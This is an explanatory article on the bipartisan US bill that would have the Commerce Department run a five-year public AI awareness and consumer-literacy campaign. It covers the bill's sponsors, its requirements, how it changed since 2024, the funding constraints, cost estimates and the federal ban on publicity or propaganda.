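# The Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act

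## What did Barragán and Obernolte introduce?

The Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act is a bill before the United States Congress that would require the Secretary of Commerce to run a national campaign teaching the public about the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence and how common it already is in daily life. The campaign would end five years after the bill became law. Representatives Nanette Barragán, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, both from California, announced the bill on 7 January 2026.

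The House bill, H.R. 7151, has a Senate companion, S. 1699, which has been before the Senate since May 2025. Both descend from a 2024 bill of the same name, S. 4596, which lapsed. The House bill is not law. It would put duties on the government, not on AI companies, and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act*, an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, classifies the 2024 bill the same way. By contrast, Obernolte's better-known FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would require developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits and report incidents, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

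### When they introduced it

Sources give two dates for the bill's introduction. In a press release of 7 January, Office of Rep. Nanette Barragán's *Reps. Barragán, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve Public Understanding* (2026), the sponsors announced that they had introduced the bill that day. The Congressional Record (2026), the official account of what happens in Congress, lists Barragán as introducing it for herself and Obernolte on 20 January. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Bills of the Week*, a column on technology legislation, reports that the pair brought the measure out earlier in the month and formally filed it on the 20th.

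The later date, 20 January, is the one that counts in law. A House bill is introduced when a member submits it electronically or drops it into the hopper, a wooden box on the House floor, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. The bill gets a number and goes to a committee only after that step, which a press release cannot replace. The government's catalogue entry for U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (2026) also gives 20 January.

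### The sponsors

Barragán has sat on the House Committee on Energy and Commerce since 2019 and serves on its subcommittees for communications and technology, health, and the environment. She also co-chairs the Steering and Policy Committee, which recommends House Democrats for committee seats, according to Office of Rep. Nanette Barragán's *Committees & Caucuses*. She was not a member of the House's 2024 task force on AI. Her earlier AI bill, the Healthcare Education in AI Literacy (HEAL A.I.) Act, introduced in November 2025, would give medical schools grants to teach students and residents how to use AI tools. Schools that took the money would have to publish how many learners had enrolled in and completed a course, according to Office of Rep. Nanette Barragán's *Rep. Barragán Introduces the HEAL A.I. Act* (2025). The Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act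 applies a similar idea to the general public, outside the classroom.

Obernolte has a longer record on the subject. He owns a video game studio and has a master's degree in AI from the University of California, Los Angeles. *Jay Obernolte*, a biography on the website of ITIF, the think tank that endorsed the bill, describes him as the only serving member of Congress with a graduate degree in the field. He too sits on Energy and Commerce and its communications and technology subcommittee. Since February 2025 he has also chaired the House science committee's research and technology subcommittee, a post his office announced in *Rep. Jay Obernolte Named Chairman of Key Science Subcommittee* (2025).

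Obernolte became known for AI policy as chair of the House's 2024 AI task force. Republican and Democratic House leaders set it up that February with twelve members from each party, and it consulted more than 100 experts, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), a release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu, a California Democrat, was its co-chair. The task force delivered its findings that December, according to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), a release from the Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries.

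Much of the legislation Obernolte has sponsored since then is more ambitious than a public information campaign. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, lists his 2025 bills to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and to widen access to resources for AI research. In April 2026 he and Lieu introduced a package of more than 20 bipartisan AI proposals. In June he and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that would regulate the largest AI developers and override state laws on how companies develop AI models. The FRONTIER Act followed in July. He also became head of the Republican Policy Committee in April, which helps set his party's legislative priorities, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks officials' ties to industry. Both sponsors of the House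 bill therefore hold party posts.

### What they announced

The sponsors named four kinds of information that Commerce would have to provide:

- job opportunities, in the federal government and outside it, for people with experience in developing, deploying or using AI
- the rights that people have in relation to AI under existing law
- good ways to recognize AI-generated media, including chatbot text and deepfakes (realistic images, video or audio, made or altered with AI, of things that did not happen)
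- how widespread AI is in everyday life, in commercial and personal uses.

The second item covers rights "under existing law", so the campaign could tell people about protections they already have but could not create new ones.

Barragán argued that AI is turning up in workplaces, online spaces and daily routines, and that people deserve clear information about how it works. She expected better-informed consumers to be better protected. Obernolte argued that many people use AI every day without a clear idea of how it works or what protections exist. He wanted them to be able to use it "confidently and responsibly", and he emphasized the jobs it is creating more than Barragán did. To show the need, the release cites a few survey figures on how little control people feel they have over AI and how many use it at work.

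The release's headline includes a promise to improve "Public Understanding and Trust", but these are separate aims that can conflict. Someone who learns how convincing a cloned voice can be may understand AI better but trust it less. Neither sponsor addressed this possibility in the announcement.

One organization endorses the bill there, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonprofit science and technology policy think tank founded in 2006. Hodan Omaar, a senior policy manager at its Center for Data Innovation, argued that gaps in AI literacy stop people from understanding how AI tools work in practice and from using them well. She said the bill would give the public the knowledge and confidence to choose AI products sensibly and get more out of them.

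Omaar's statement makes a case for AI adoption. It doesn't mention deepfakes, fraud or legal rights, though two of the four items on the sponsors' list concern those protections. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all of which would gain if more people used AI. It also lists drug makers, railways, film studios and charitable foundations, but it gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much of the budget comes from companies that sell AI. None of this makes Omaar's argument wrong, but it does make the endorsement weak evidence of support beyond the technology industry and its allies.

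### How a bill becomes law

The House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which helps its sponsors somewhat, since both sit on that committee. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* (2023) that members may prefer a referral to their own committee because it keeps them involved in what happens next.

Every committee receives far more bills than it can examine, and its chair decides which ones to take up. The committee may then hold a hearing, where outside witnesses give their views. The key step is the markup, a meeting where members propose and vote on changes to the text. It ends when a majority votes to report the bill, which means sending it to the full House with a recommendation, but many bills are never reported.

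The majority party's leaders largely control which bills reach the House floor, meaning the full chamber. Most of those bills come up under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires approval from two-thirds of the members voting. The procedure suits narrow bills with support in both parties. Nextgov/FCW reported that in the same week Barragán filed her bill, the House voted 395 to 14 to pass the AI for Main Street Act, which would have small business development centers help firms with AI. The comparison is rough, but it suggests a modest AI education bill can pass the House easily once leaders schedule a vote.

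Bills are harder to pass in the Senate. Most questions there have no limit on debate, and ending debate on a bill usually takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. Senators often avoid this step by unanimous consent, but any one senator can prevent that by objecting.

Both chambers have to pass the bill with identical wording before it can go to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but according to the Congressional Research Service it rarely succeeds. Each Congress lasts two years, and the 119th covers 2025 and 2026. Any bill that has not become law by the end of a Congress dies, and a sponsor who wants to try again has to introduce a new one.

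A companion bill is the same or nearly the same text introduced by an ally in the other chamber, which saves time by letting both chambers work on the idea at once. Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, introduced the Senate bill on 8 May 2025, eight months before Barragán and Obernolte announced theirs. U.S. Congress' *S. 1699* (2025) also lists the Democrats Brian Schatz and Mark Kelly and the Republican Mike Rounds. Its official statement of purpose matches that of the House bill word for word. Progress on one bill does not advance the other, and only one can reach the president. For that to happen, either the House would have to pass S. 1699 or the Senate would have to pass H.R. 7151.

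### Permission, money and the Commerce Department

Even a signed law may not come with money. In Congress, an authorization permits a programme or its funding, and a separate appropriation provides the money. The Constitution requires this second step, because money may leave the Treasury only through "Appropriations made by Law". The Congressional Record lists that clause as the authority for two spending bills filed on the same day as the House bill.

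Barragán's medical school bill, for example, would authorize $1 million a year for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, with a cap of $100,000 a year for each school, enough for ten schools at the full rate. Even if Congress passed it, the health agency in charge would have to wait for an appropriation before it could pay out any money. The House bill for the AI awareness campaign authorizes no additional funds, according to a summary on BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service.

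The Department of Commerce, which would have to work within those terms, handles trade, economic statistics and technology. It includes the Census Bureau and the Patent and Trademark Office, and it already does a good deal of work on AI, mostly through two other agencies.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement laboratory that also develops technical standards. Its AI work is largely tests and voluntary guidance for companies, and it has no general power to regulate them. Members of Congress tend to assign technical work on AI to NIST. The April 2026 package from Lieu and Obernolte would direct it to identify and promote best practices for the transparency, safety, security and performance of AI. Obernolte's June draft would have it design a standard template for documenting AI models. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section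 Summary*, the same draft would permanently establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI systems, and authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. The center's tasks would include supporting tools that detect AI-generated content, which is close to the third item on the House bill's list.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is more of a policy office. It advises the president on telecommunications and the internet, manages the federal government's use of radio frequencies, and runs grant programmes that extend broadband to places without it. NIST usually addresses engineers and companies, while NTIA's broadband work reaches households, though mostly through state governments and internet providers.

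## What would the bill make the Commerce Department do?

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to set up a national "public awareness, education, and consumer literacy campaign". The campaign would aim to tell people how common AI is in their daily lives and to improve their "AI consumer literacy". The Secretary would have to coordinate with the heads of other relevant agencies, including NIST and NTIA. The rest of the bill covers what the campaign must contain, how Commerce must spread and measure it, and when it ends.

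The quotations below come from the official congressional text of the Senate companion bill. There is good evidence that the House bill matches it. The legislation tracker LegiList lists the two bills as identical, and another tracker, LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB7151*, marks them "Same As". The summary of the House bill in BillTrack50's *HR7151* follows the Senate text nearly point by point, from consumer literacy to the five-year limit. PolicyRisk's summary includes several details that BillTrack50 leaves out, such as the 180-day deadline, baseline data, small-business partners and yearly reports.

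BillTrack50's AI-generated summary describes the campaign as covering "the benefits and risks of AI products", while the Senate text has "capabilities and limitations". This is most likely a loose paraphrase, but the summaries alone can't rule out a small difference in the House bill's wording.

Nearly every provision of the bill uses "shall", which in legislation creates a duty, rather than "may", which gives permission. The Secretary's only clearly optional power is to select private or nonprofit organizations with experience of public service campaigns to help distribute the materials.

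The bill would leave the Secretary of Commerce free to run a large campaign or quite a small one. Several of the duties are only to "consider", "promote" or "consult", and others apply "as needed" or as the Secretary deems appropriate. The bill sets no minimum number of advertisements, no target audience size and no minimum budget. It also authorizes no new money and has no penalty for a missed deadline.

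### What "AI consumer literacy" means

Under the bill's definition, a literate consumer understands what different kinds of AI can and cannot do, and can understand and use the information that comes with AI products and services. Both abilities are meant to support "responsible decisions about exposure to and the acquisition and use of" those products.

For someone deciding whether to use a chatbot for health questions, the first part of the definition covers knowing that the chatbot can give a fluent but wrong answer. The second covers being able to read the provider's description of what the product is for and what happens to the medical details people type in. With both, the person can decide whether to use the chatbot and for which questions. The word "exposure" extends the definition slightly beyond products people choose, to AI they encounter without choosing it, such as an automated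 agent that answers a company's phone line.

This is still knowledge for consumers. The definition offers little to someone who wants to know, as a citizen, how a police department uses face recognition or whether Congress should regulate AI developers.

The bill uses the definition of "artificial intelligence" in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Congress wrote that definition before chatbots became popular, and it doesn't mention generating text or images. This omission probably doesn't matter, because the bill's list of campaign topics explicitly includes content generation. The bill doesn't define "provenance information" (data that shows where a piece of digital media came from and whether anyone altered it), although one of its main requirements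 depends on the term.

### The seven requirements

The Secretary would have to:

1. choose key performance indicators (numbers that show how well the campaign is meeting its aims), collect baseline data, measure the results and evaluate the campaign
2. help people get and exchange information about their legal rights in relation to AI
3. identify and promote good ways to detect provenance information in digital media, and warn the people most vulnerable to AI scams
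4. produce and distribute materials on AI in daily life
5. consult the head of the Small Business Administration on the parts of the campaign meant for small business owners
6. consider the needs of different regions, economies and groups of people
7. coordinate and promote campaign efforts by states and localities, including partnerships between governments, nonprofits and private companies.

Under the first requirement, Commerce would have to include four indicators: how many people the campaign reaches, how much they engage with it, whether they adopt the practices it recommends, and how satisfied they are with its materials. Commerce could add others. Because the baseline measures what people knew or did before the campaign, Commerce would have to design its measures and collect the first data before the campaign starts, within the same 180 days it has for everything else.

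The third requirement would give Commerce two different jobs. One is to offer guidance on tools and methods for distinguishing human-made media from media that algorithms have generated or significantly modified. The bill says the latter "may include" deepfakes and chatbot output. Read literally, that makes both optional, whereas the 2024 bill simply included them. Still, it is hard to see how Commerce could give guidance on AI-generated media without covering deepfakes, and the sponsors' list in the release from Rep. Nanette Barragán's office includes both.

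Commerce would also have to identify groups that are especially susceptible to AI-enabled fraud, "including senior citizens", and run targeted outreach to inform them and "inoculate" them against it. Older people are the only group the text names here, so Commerce would have to decide which other groups to include.

Most of the campaign's content falls under the fourth requirement, which has seven topics of its own:

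- the tasks AI performs, such as classification, prediction, product recommendation, autonomous decision-making, dictation, translation, and generating text, images, video or speech
- applications that make individuals more productive, such as text-to-speech, real-time route planning and predictive text
- commercial applications, such as automated decision-making, fraud detection and financial trading
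- what AI consumer products can and cannot do, including the questions to ask a provider and the legal considerations in using them
- specialized examples of use in personal finance, healthcare recommendations, communication, creative work and business management
- widely accepted ways to protect personal data
- job opportunities for people with AI experience, including in the federal government and in higher education.

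Some topics would be much more useful to people than others. Learning that route planning uses AI gives them some idea of how widespread the technology is, but probably doesn't change what they do. A list of questions to ask the maker of a budgeting app, such as what the app does with bank records and who is responsible when its advice is wrong, could change whether they install it. The bill does not prioritize either topic, so Commerce would decide how much attention each gets.

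The four-item list in the sponsors' January press release left out the scam outreach, the advice on personal data, the small-business work and all the measurement provisions.

### Getting the materials to the public

Commerce would have to publish all the campaign's materials on a website or webpage that works on phones, and make them available in "a variety of languages". The Secretary would choose the languages and could use machine translation.

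The Secretary would have to distribute the campaign's core messages through several channels, including television, radio and internet platforms, and through advertisements on them, so a webpage alone would not be enough. This is one of the firmer duties in the bill because it names the media and uses "shall", but it doesn't set a quantity. A few public service announcements in donated airtime would count as using television, as would a year of prime-time advertising.

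The bill would require Commerce to work with the Small Business Administration to share relevant materials with small business owners through organizations that advise them. It names small business development centers, SCORE (a network of volunteer mentors), veteran business opportunity centers, and Apex Accelerators, which help firms compete for government contracts. These organizations already have clients and advisers, so this may be the easiest part of the campaign to carry out.

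Each year, Commerce would have to update both the materials and the indicators, but only "as needed" to reflect significant new products and services, new consumer concerns, or results from the indicators. Advice on spotting a fake image can go out of date in less than a year, but Commerce would be free to revise the website more often.

### Whom Commerce would have to consult

The bill would require the department to consult outsiders and government officials. The outsiders must come from universities and research, from private industry, from community development organizations that have worked with AI, from other private, nonprofit and public organizations, and from state, local, Tribal and territorial governments. The companies consulted must have different roles in the use of AI, and must include some that develop AI systems and some that deploy them. The bill doesn't name consumer groups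 or labor unions, though they would fit under nonprofit organizations.

Six officials are on the list:

- the chairman of the Consumer Product Safety Commission
- the Secretary of Education
- the director of NIST
- the director of the National Science Foundation
- the administrator of NTIA
- the administrator of the Small Business Administration.

Surprisingly, the list omits the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC acts against deceptive business practices and collects fraud reports from the public, so it knows more about consumer scams than any of the six agencies listed. The Secretary could still include it, either as a "relevant" agency or under the final entry for any other official with relevant expertise, but would not have to.

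Commerce would have to consult others, but the bill doesn't require it to publish drafts for comment, to follow a recommendation or explain why it rejected one, or to disclose whom it spoke to. It would have to consult companies that sell AI about a campaign meant to help people judge their products, and those companies could also become partners in running it. Including them makes sense because they know what their products do. But the bill has no conflict-of-interest rule for the campaign, and the public might never learn who gave which advice.

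### Five years and four reports

The launch deadline and the sunset (the date on which the campaign must end) both run from enactment, the day the bill becomes law. The deadlines for reports to Congress run from the day the Secretary starts the campaign. If Commerce took the full 180 days to launch the campaign, the timetable would be roughly as follows.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The bill becomes law |
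| 180 | Deadline for launching the campaign |
| 545 | First report due |
| 910 | Second report due |
| 1,275 | Third report due |
| 1,640 | Fourth report due |
| 1,826 | The campaign ends |

The "five-year" campaign would thus run for about 1,646 days, or four and a half years. A fifth report would fall due around day 2,005, after the campaign had ended and the sunset had ended the duty to report. The Secretary would not have to report on the campaign's last 186 days, about six months. The text has no provision for a closing report, although in those months Commerce could say most about what the whole campaign had achieved.

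If the campaign began early, on day 90, the fourth report would be due on day 1,550 and the unreported period at the end would grow to 276 days. Launching late would shorten the campaign, because the sunset is counted from enactment. If the campaign began a year after the deadline, it would run for about three and a half years and produce only three reports.

Each report would have to list the indicators and their measured values, summarize all the campaign's materials, and recommend further action, particularly where results had fallen short. The reports would go to the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The House bill is before the Energy and Commerce Committee, so if its text is identical to the Senate bill's, the House committee now handling the bill would not receive the reports. The bill does not require Commerce to publish them.

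### What changed after 2024

The three bills share a name and a long title, the sentence at the head of a bill that states its purpose, but their contents have changed a good deal. The table uses official congressional texts to compare the 2024 bill, as the Senate Commerce Committee sent it to the full Senate that December, with the 2025 text.

| | The 2024 bill | The Senate companion |
|---|---|---|
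| Main duty | Inform people about AI's benefits, risks and prevalence | Inform people about AI's prevalence and improve AI consumer literacy |
| Definition of literacy | None | Yes |
| Indicators | Commerce chooses them and collects baseline data | Commerce must include four named indicators and measure them |
| Channels | None named | Website, television, radio, internet, several languages, small-business advisers |
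| Officials to consult | None named | Six |
| Updates | None required | Yearly, as needed |
| Reports to Congress | One, with the indicators | Yearly, with the measured results |
| End date | None | Five years after enactment |
| New money | None | None |

The later text is better on accountability. The 2024 bill would have required Commerce to send Congress a single report listing the indicators it had chosen, but not necessarily the results. The campaign could then have continued indefinitely without further reports. The later text limits how long the campaign can run and requires Commerce to disclose the results every year.

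Much of the new material seems to come from another bill. In September 2024 Representatives Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, and Marc Molinaro, a New York Republican, introduced the Consumers LEARN AI Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Consumer Literacy and Empowerment to Advance Responsible Navigation of Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024). Its definition of literacy is almost word for word the one in the Senate companion, as are its list of AI tasks, its five areas for examples of use, and its provisions on broadcasting and small-business advisers. The Delaware radio station WGMD reported that Mark Kelly and Mike Rounds had introduced the Senate version. Neither senator sponsored the 2024 awareness bill when it was introduced, but both joined its successor in May 2025. This suggests that the senators merged the two proposals.

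The merger dropped several requirements that were in the Consumers LEARN AI Act. That bill would have made Commerce write a national strategy before producing any materials. It would have required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to review the government's existing AI literacy efforts first. Commerce would also have had to hire an outside organization to evaluate the campaign and list in its reports the people it had consulted. The Senate companion includes none of these requirements and leaves Commerce to evaluate its own work.

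Smaller edits follow the same pattern. The later text changes "safe and responsible decisions" to "responsible decisions", and its duty to update the materials refers to new "consumer concerns" instead of new "consumer harms". It also contains no findings, whereas the earlier bill included a finding that consumer education can supplement, but not replace, AI companies' responsibility to make their products safe.

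One change, however, made the bill less favorable to the AI industry. The Consumers LEARN AI Act suggested judging the campaign partly by consumers' adoption of AI products and satisfaction with them, so a rise in AI sales could have counted as success. The Senate companion instead uses the adoption of best practices and satisfaction with the campaign's own materials, which suit a public education campaign much better.

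### Do "benefits" and "risks" still matter?

The 2024 bill would have required a campaign about "the benefits of, risks relating to, and the prevalence of" AI. In the later text, that wording appears only in the long title, while the provision requiring the campaign mentions prevalence and consumer literacy. The sponsors still describe the campaign as informing people about benefits and risks, both in *Kelly, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Raise Awareness, Boost Public Trust*, from Sen. Mark Kelly's office, and in Barragán's release.

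The duty set out in the bill's text carries much more legal weight than the title. Courts may use a statute's title to interpret an ambiguous phrase, but a title can't create a duty that the text leaves out. Press releases carry even less weight. If someone complained that the campaign omitted a particular risk, Commerce could answer that the law never required it to cover risks as such.

A campaign that only promoted AI would break the law under either version of the bill. Commerce would have to explain the limitations of AI products, warn vulnerable people about scams, give advice on protecting personal data and tell people about their legal rights.

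A limitation is something a system does badly, such as a chatbot inventing a court case, but many risks come from what a system does well. A cloned voice is dangerous because it is convincing, and a chatbot companion may foster dependence because it is good company. The scam provision covers cloned voices, but nothing in the text clearly covers dependence on chatbots or the risk that AI will do someone's job well enough to replace them. The Secretary could reasonably include these risks under "capabilities" or leave them out.

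The 2024 wording was also loose. It required information about risks without specifying which, so Commerce could have complied with a page on scams and privacy. The change therefore has a modest effect. It replaces a general duty that critics could have cited with specific duties that cover the most familiar consumer harms. Commerce may still discuss about as broad a range of topics as before.

The same edit also removed "benefits" from the duty, so it doesn't obviously favor people who are enthusiastic about AI over those who worry about it. The sponsors also differ in emphasis. Kelly spoke of consumers learning about "opportunities and risks". Young, the lead sponsor, said people should be able to recognize AI and "maximize the use of it in their daily lives", according to a statement quoted by FedScoop, a news site covering federal technology. Either could read the text as supporting his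 emphasis, and the tone of the campaign would depend mostly on who was running Commerce.

### What the text leaves out

The bill doesn't expressly mention severe or catastrophic risks, such as AI systems that help people build weapons or that escape human control. The 2024 bill didn't either, though the subject would have fit naturally under its general reference to risks. Under the later text, Commerce could raise these risks when explaining what different kinds of AI can do, but the focus on products and services suggests other topics, since someone choosing a phone app can do little about the chance of a catastrophe.

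Rep. Jay Obernolte's June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, defines "catastrophic risk". According to his office's section-by-section summary, AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a framework for assessing such risks and hire licensed outside auditors to check that they follow it. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. It is reasonable to put this burden on the companies able to reduce the danger, but neither the draft nor the public awareness bill would require anyone to explain the danger to the public.

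The awareness bill covers "workforce opportunities" for people with AI experience but has nothing for workers whose jobs AI might eliminate. Obernolte's draft would require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, and the Labor Department to publish employment forecasts for the occupations most sensitive to AI.

The awareness bill doesn't mention children or parents either, though Commerce would have to consult the Secretary of Education. Commerce could count them among the groups whose needs it must consider, but it would not have to produce anything for them, whereas the bill specifies outreach to older people and small business owners. The June draft again comes closer to covering them, with National Science Foundation grants for research on teaching AI literacy from kindergarten through high school.

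## Could Commerce run the campaign without new money?

Commerce could legally run the campaign on money it already has, but that money would probably cover only a small campaign. The last subsection of the Senate companion begins "No additional funds are authorized to be appropriated", and the 2024 bill, as introduced, contains the same sentence.

The clause authorizes no extra money. Commerce could still spend what Congress has already given it, and the Secretary would still have to carry out every duty in the rest of the bill. The clause also would not bind a later Congress. An appropriation is itself a law, so Congress could put $20 million for the campaign into a spending bill the following year. Opponents could object, because House rules generally bar spending bills from funding things that no law has authorized, but the House often waives those rules.

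Sponsors have political reasons to include such a clause. It lets members who oppose new spending vote for the bill, and it makes senators less likely to object to passing it by unanimous consent. But the campaign would have to compete for money with work the department has already planned, and the Secretary would decide which takes priority.

### Paying for a new duty from old money

Since 1809, the purpose statute has required agencies to spend each appropriation only on the purposes for which Congress made it. When Congress gives an agency a new duty but no money for it, the agency may use an existing appropriation if the duty is closely enough related to that appropriation's purpose, according to the Government Accountability Office's guide *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2017). In 1935, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission got approval to use its general operating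 money for duties that Congress had added after appropriating it.

The campaign would probably pass this test, because the bill would make it part of Commerce's work and NIST and NTIA already deal with AI. But the department's money is divided among separate appropriations, and an agency needs specific legal authority to move money between them. Annual spending acts usually allow Commerce only small transfers, so the Secretary could not freely collect a few million dollars from each bureau.

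An agency also has a reason not to pay for the campaign before Congress funds it. If NTIA paid for the first year and Congress then appropriated money for the campaign, NTIA could not use that money to repay its own account without a law allowing it, according to GAO.

### What "not estimated" means

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that estimates what bills would cost, covered the 2024 bill in one table row and a short note. CBO's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) lists no effect on revenues or direct spending from 2025 to 2034. Direct spending is spending that doesn't need a yearly appropriation, such as Social Security benefits. The table lists spending subject to appropriation from 2025 to 2029 as "Not estimated".

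The bill creates no tax, fee or benefit, so CBO would have entered the same two zeros whether the campaign cost $1 million or $1 billion. Any cost would fall in the third column, where CBO did not calculate a figure.

Thirteen of the 14 bills in the table have the same entry, including one that would authorize $150 million for clearing debris from orbit and another that would have made Commerce promote music tourism. When CBO (2025) examined a later version of the tourism bill, it concluded that the bill would affect spending subject to appropriation and noted that Congress had appropriated $3.5 million in 2024 for a related law on promoting travel. The awareness campaign would also cost money, and without new funding Commerce would have to do less of something else.

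### What a similar campaign would cost

The best available guide is CBO's work on the American Cybersecurity Literacy Act. That bill would create a multilingual campaign to teach people habits like recognizing phishing emails and changing default passwords. Obernolte introduced the latest House version in March 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *American Cybersecurity Literacy Act*, 2025).

CBO's *S. 2201, American Cybersecurity Literacy Act* (2023) puts the cost of a Senate version that NIST would have run at $130 million over 2024–2028. Spending would rise from $21 million in the first year to $29 million in the fifth, averaging $26 million a year. The money would pay for staff, training, contractors, planning, advertising, events and overhead such as rent. An earlier CBO estimate (2022) was $98 million, but it covered only about four years of campaigning, so the yearly cost was nearly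 the same.

The United States has roughly 267 million adults, so $26 million a year is about 10 cents per adult. The table shows the same calculation for the other federal campaigns that CBO used for comparison.

| Campaign | Cost a year | Cost per adult a year |
|---|---|---|
| Other federal outreach, low end | $10 million | 4 cents |
| Other federal outreach, high end | $25 million | 9 cents |
| Cybersecurity literacy, 2023 estimate | $26 million | 10 cents |
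| Anti-tobacco campaigns | Over $100 million | Over 37 cents |

At $26 million a year, the AI Campaign would cost about $117 million over its four and a half years, or 44 cents per adult. This is only a rough guide. CBO based its figure for the cybersecurity campaign on other campaigns and on information from NTIA, and it warned that the campaign's size was unknown. A campaign on the anti-tobacco scale could cost far more, and one like the Transportation Department's railroad-crossing safety reminders could cost less. The same uncertainty applies to the AI Campaign.

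A full version would probably cost more than the cybersecurity campaign. It would cover subjects ranging from legal rights to careers, while the cybersecurity bill mostly covers a short list of precautions. Commerce would have to collect baseline data and find out whether people had adopted its advice, which would probably mean paying for surveys. Its advice on fake images would also need revising more often than advice on passwords.

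Advertising could change the total cost the most. The Department of Homeland Security spent $20 million on one series of advertisements in 2026, according to *DHS spends $20M in taxpayer funds on ad campaign promoting Trump administration* (Miller, 2026). That is more than three-quarters of the whole cybersecurity campaign's average annual cost.

The Secretary could meet the bill's requirements with very little advertising, and could keep other costs down by using machine translation and the Small Business Administration's partners.

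### What NIST and NTIA could spare

NIST has much more money it could draw on than NTIA. In recent years Congress has given NIST's main research account around $1 billion a year and NTIA's salaries and expenses account roughly $50 million to $60 million. A $26 million campaign would take under 3 percent of the NIST account but about half of the NTIA account. NTIA also manages billions of dollars in broadband grants, but Congress provided that money for broadband, so the purpose statute would bar NTIA from spending most of it on the campaign.

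Staffing is a problem at both agencies. NIST employs thousands of people, but most are scientists, engineers and technicians, and few would know how to plan a television campaign. NTIA's staff works more closely on public policy and has experience working with states, but it is much smaller, and losing even ten people would noticeably affect the agency's other work.

CBO sometimes expects NIST to take on new work without new money. In an estimate for H.R. 3259, CBO (2026) expected the agency to meet one requirement "using existing resources" because it was already developing the relevant standards. CBO estimated that a new grant programme in the same bill would cost about $30 million a year. By that reasoning, guidance on detecting AI-generated media might add little to NIST's costs because it is close to the agency's present work, but consumer advertising is much further from that work.

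### A campaign on a small budget

If Commerce could find $2 million a year, less than one cent per adult, it could write the materials, publish them on a website and translate them by machine. Small-business advisers could pass on the parts relevant to their clients, and states and nonprofits could distribute the rest. This could satisfy the bill if some of the material also reached television and radio.

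Donated airtime is the obvious way to broadcast the campaign without new money. The Advertising Council, a nonprofit, has long organized public service campaigns for which advertising agencies donate creative work and broadcasters donate airtime. The Secretary could choose it as a partner. Commerce worked with it in the 1970s on a national campaign to improve public understanding of the American economic system.

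Somebody still has to pay for production and manage the contract. The government chose the Council in October 1973 to run an energy-saving campaign. The contract expired in September 1975, but GAO reported in 1977 that disputes over it were still preventing a final financial settlement. Broadcasters also decide when to run donated advertisements, so Commerce would have little control over who saw them. That would be a particular problem for the scam warnings, which have to reach the people most at risk.

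Companies could offer cash instead. The law normally requires agencies to turn over money they receive to the Treasury. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes this law as keeping agencies dependent on Congress for funds. However, a separate statute lets the Secretary of Commerce accept gifts to support the department's work, so AI companies could help pay for the campaign. This would ease the budget problem but make the campaign somewhat less credible, because it is supposed to teach people to question those companies' products.

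### The ban on "publicity or propaganda"

Any money Commerce spends on the campaign would be subject to a ban on using appropriations for "publicity or propaganda" that Congress has not authorized. Representative Lawrence Smith introduced the ban in 1951, after members of Congress objected to a speaking campaign for a national healthcare plan by Oscar Ewing, head of the Federal Security Agency. Congress has kept some form of the ban in its annual spending acts ever since, and later versions cover the whole government and its contractors.

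The ban does not define "publicity" or "propaganda". GAO has interpreted it as forbidding self-aggrandizement (publicity that stresses an agency's or official's importance), covert propaganda (material that hides the agency's role from its audience) and purely partisan material. Agencies may still explain and defend their policies, including controversial ones.

The AI Campaign would start from a strong legal position because Congress would have ordered it. In 1975, GAO approved Commerce's campaign with the Advertising Council because the department has a duty to promote commerce and the campaign did not glorify the department. A cheerful campaign about AI would probably be legal for the same reasons.

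The campaign would not have to be balanced either. In 2004 GAO reviewed a flyer and advertisements from the Department of Health and Human Services about changes to Medicare, the health insurance programme mainly for older people. It found notable omissions of fact but no violation. This ban would therefore probably do little to stop Commerce from overselling AI.

Commerce would be more likely to break the rule by concealing its role. The same Medicare campaign included ready-made television news stories that didn't tell viewers the government had produced them. GAO ruled that these were covert propaganda, even though the stations knew their source, because the viewers were the intended audience. In 2015 GAO found a similar violation by the Environmental Protection Agency, which had written a message for supporters to share from their own social media accounts but had not identified itself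 in the message as the author.

A campaign with little money would run this risk more often, because it would depend on other people to spread its messages. If Commerce supplied an article to a local newspaper or a script to a popular video creator, the audience would have to be told that Commerce was behind it. This requirement would not apply to a nonprofit that wrote material on its own initiative, or to an AI company that paid for its own advertisements, however promotional they were.

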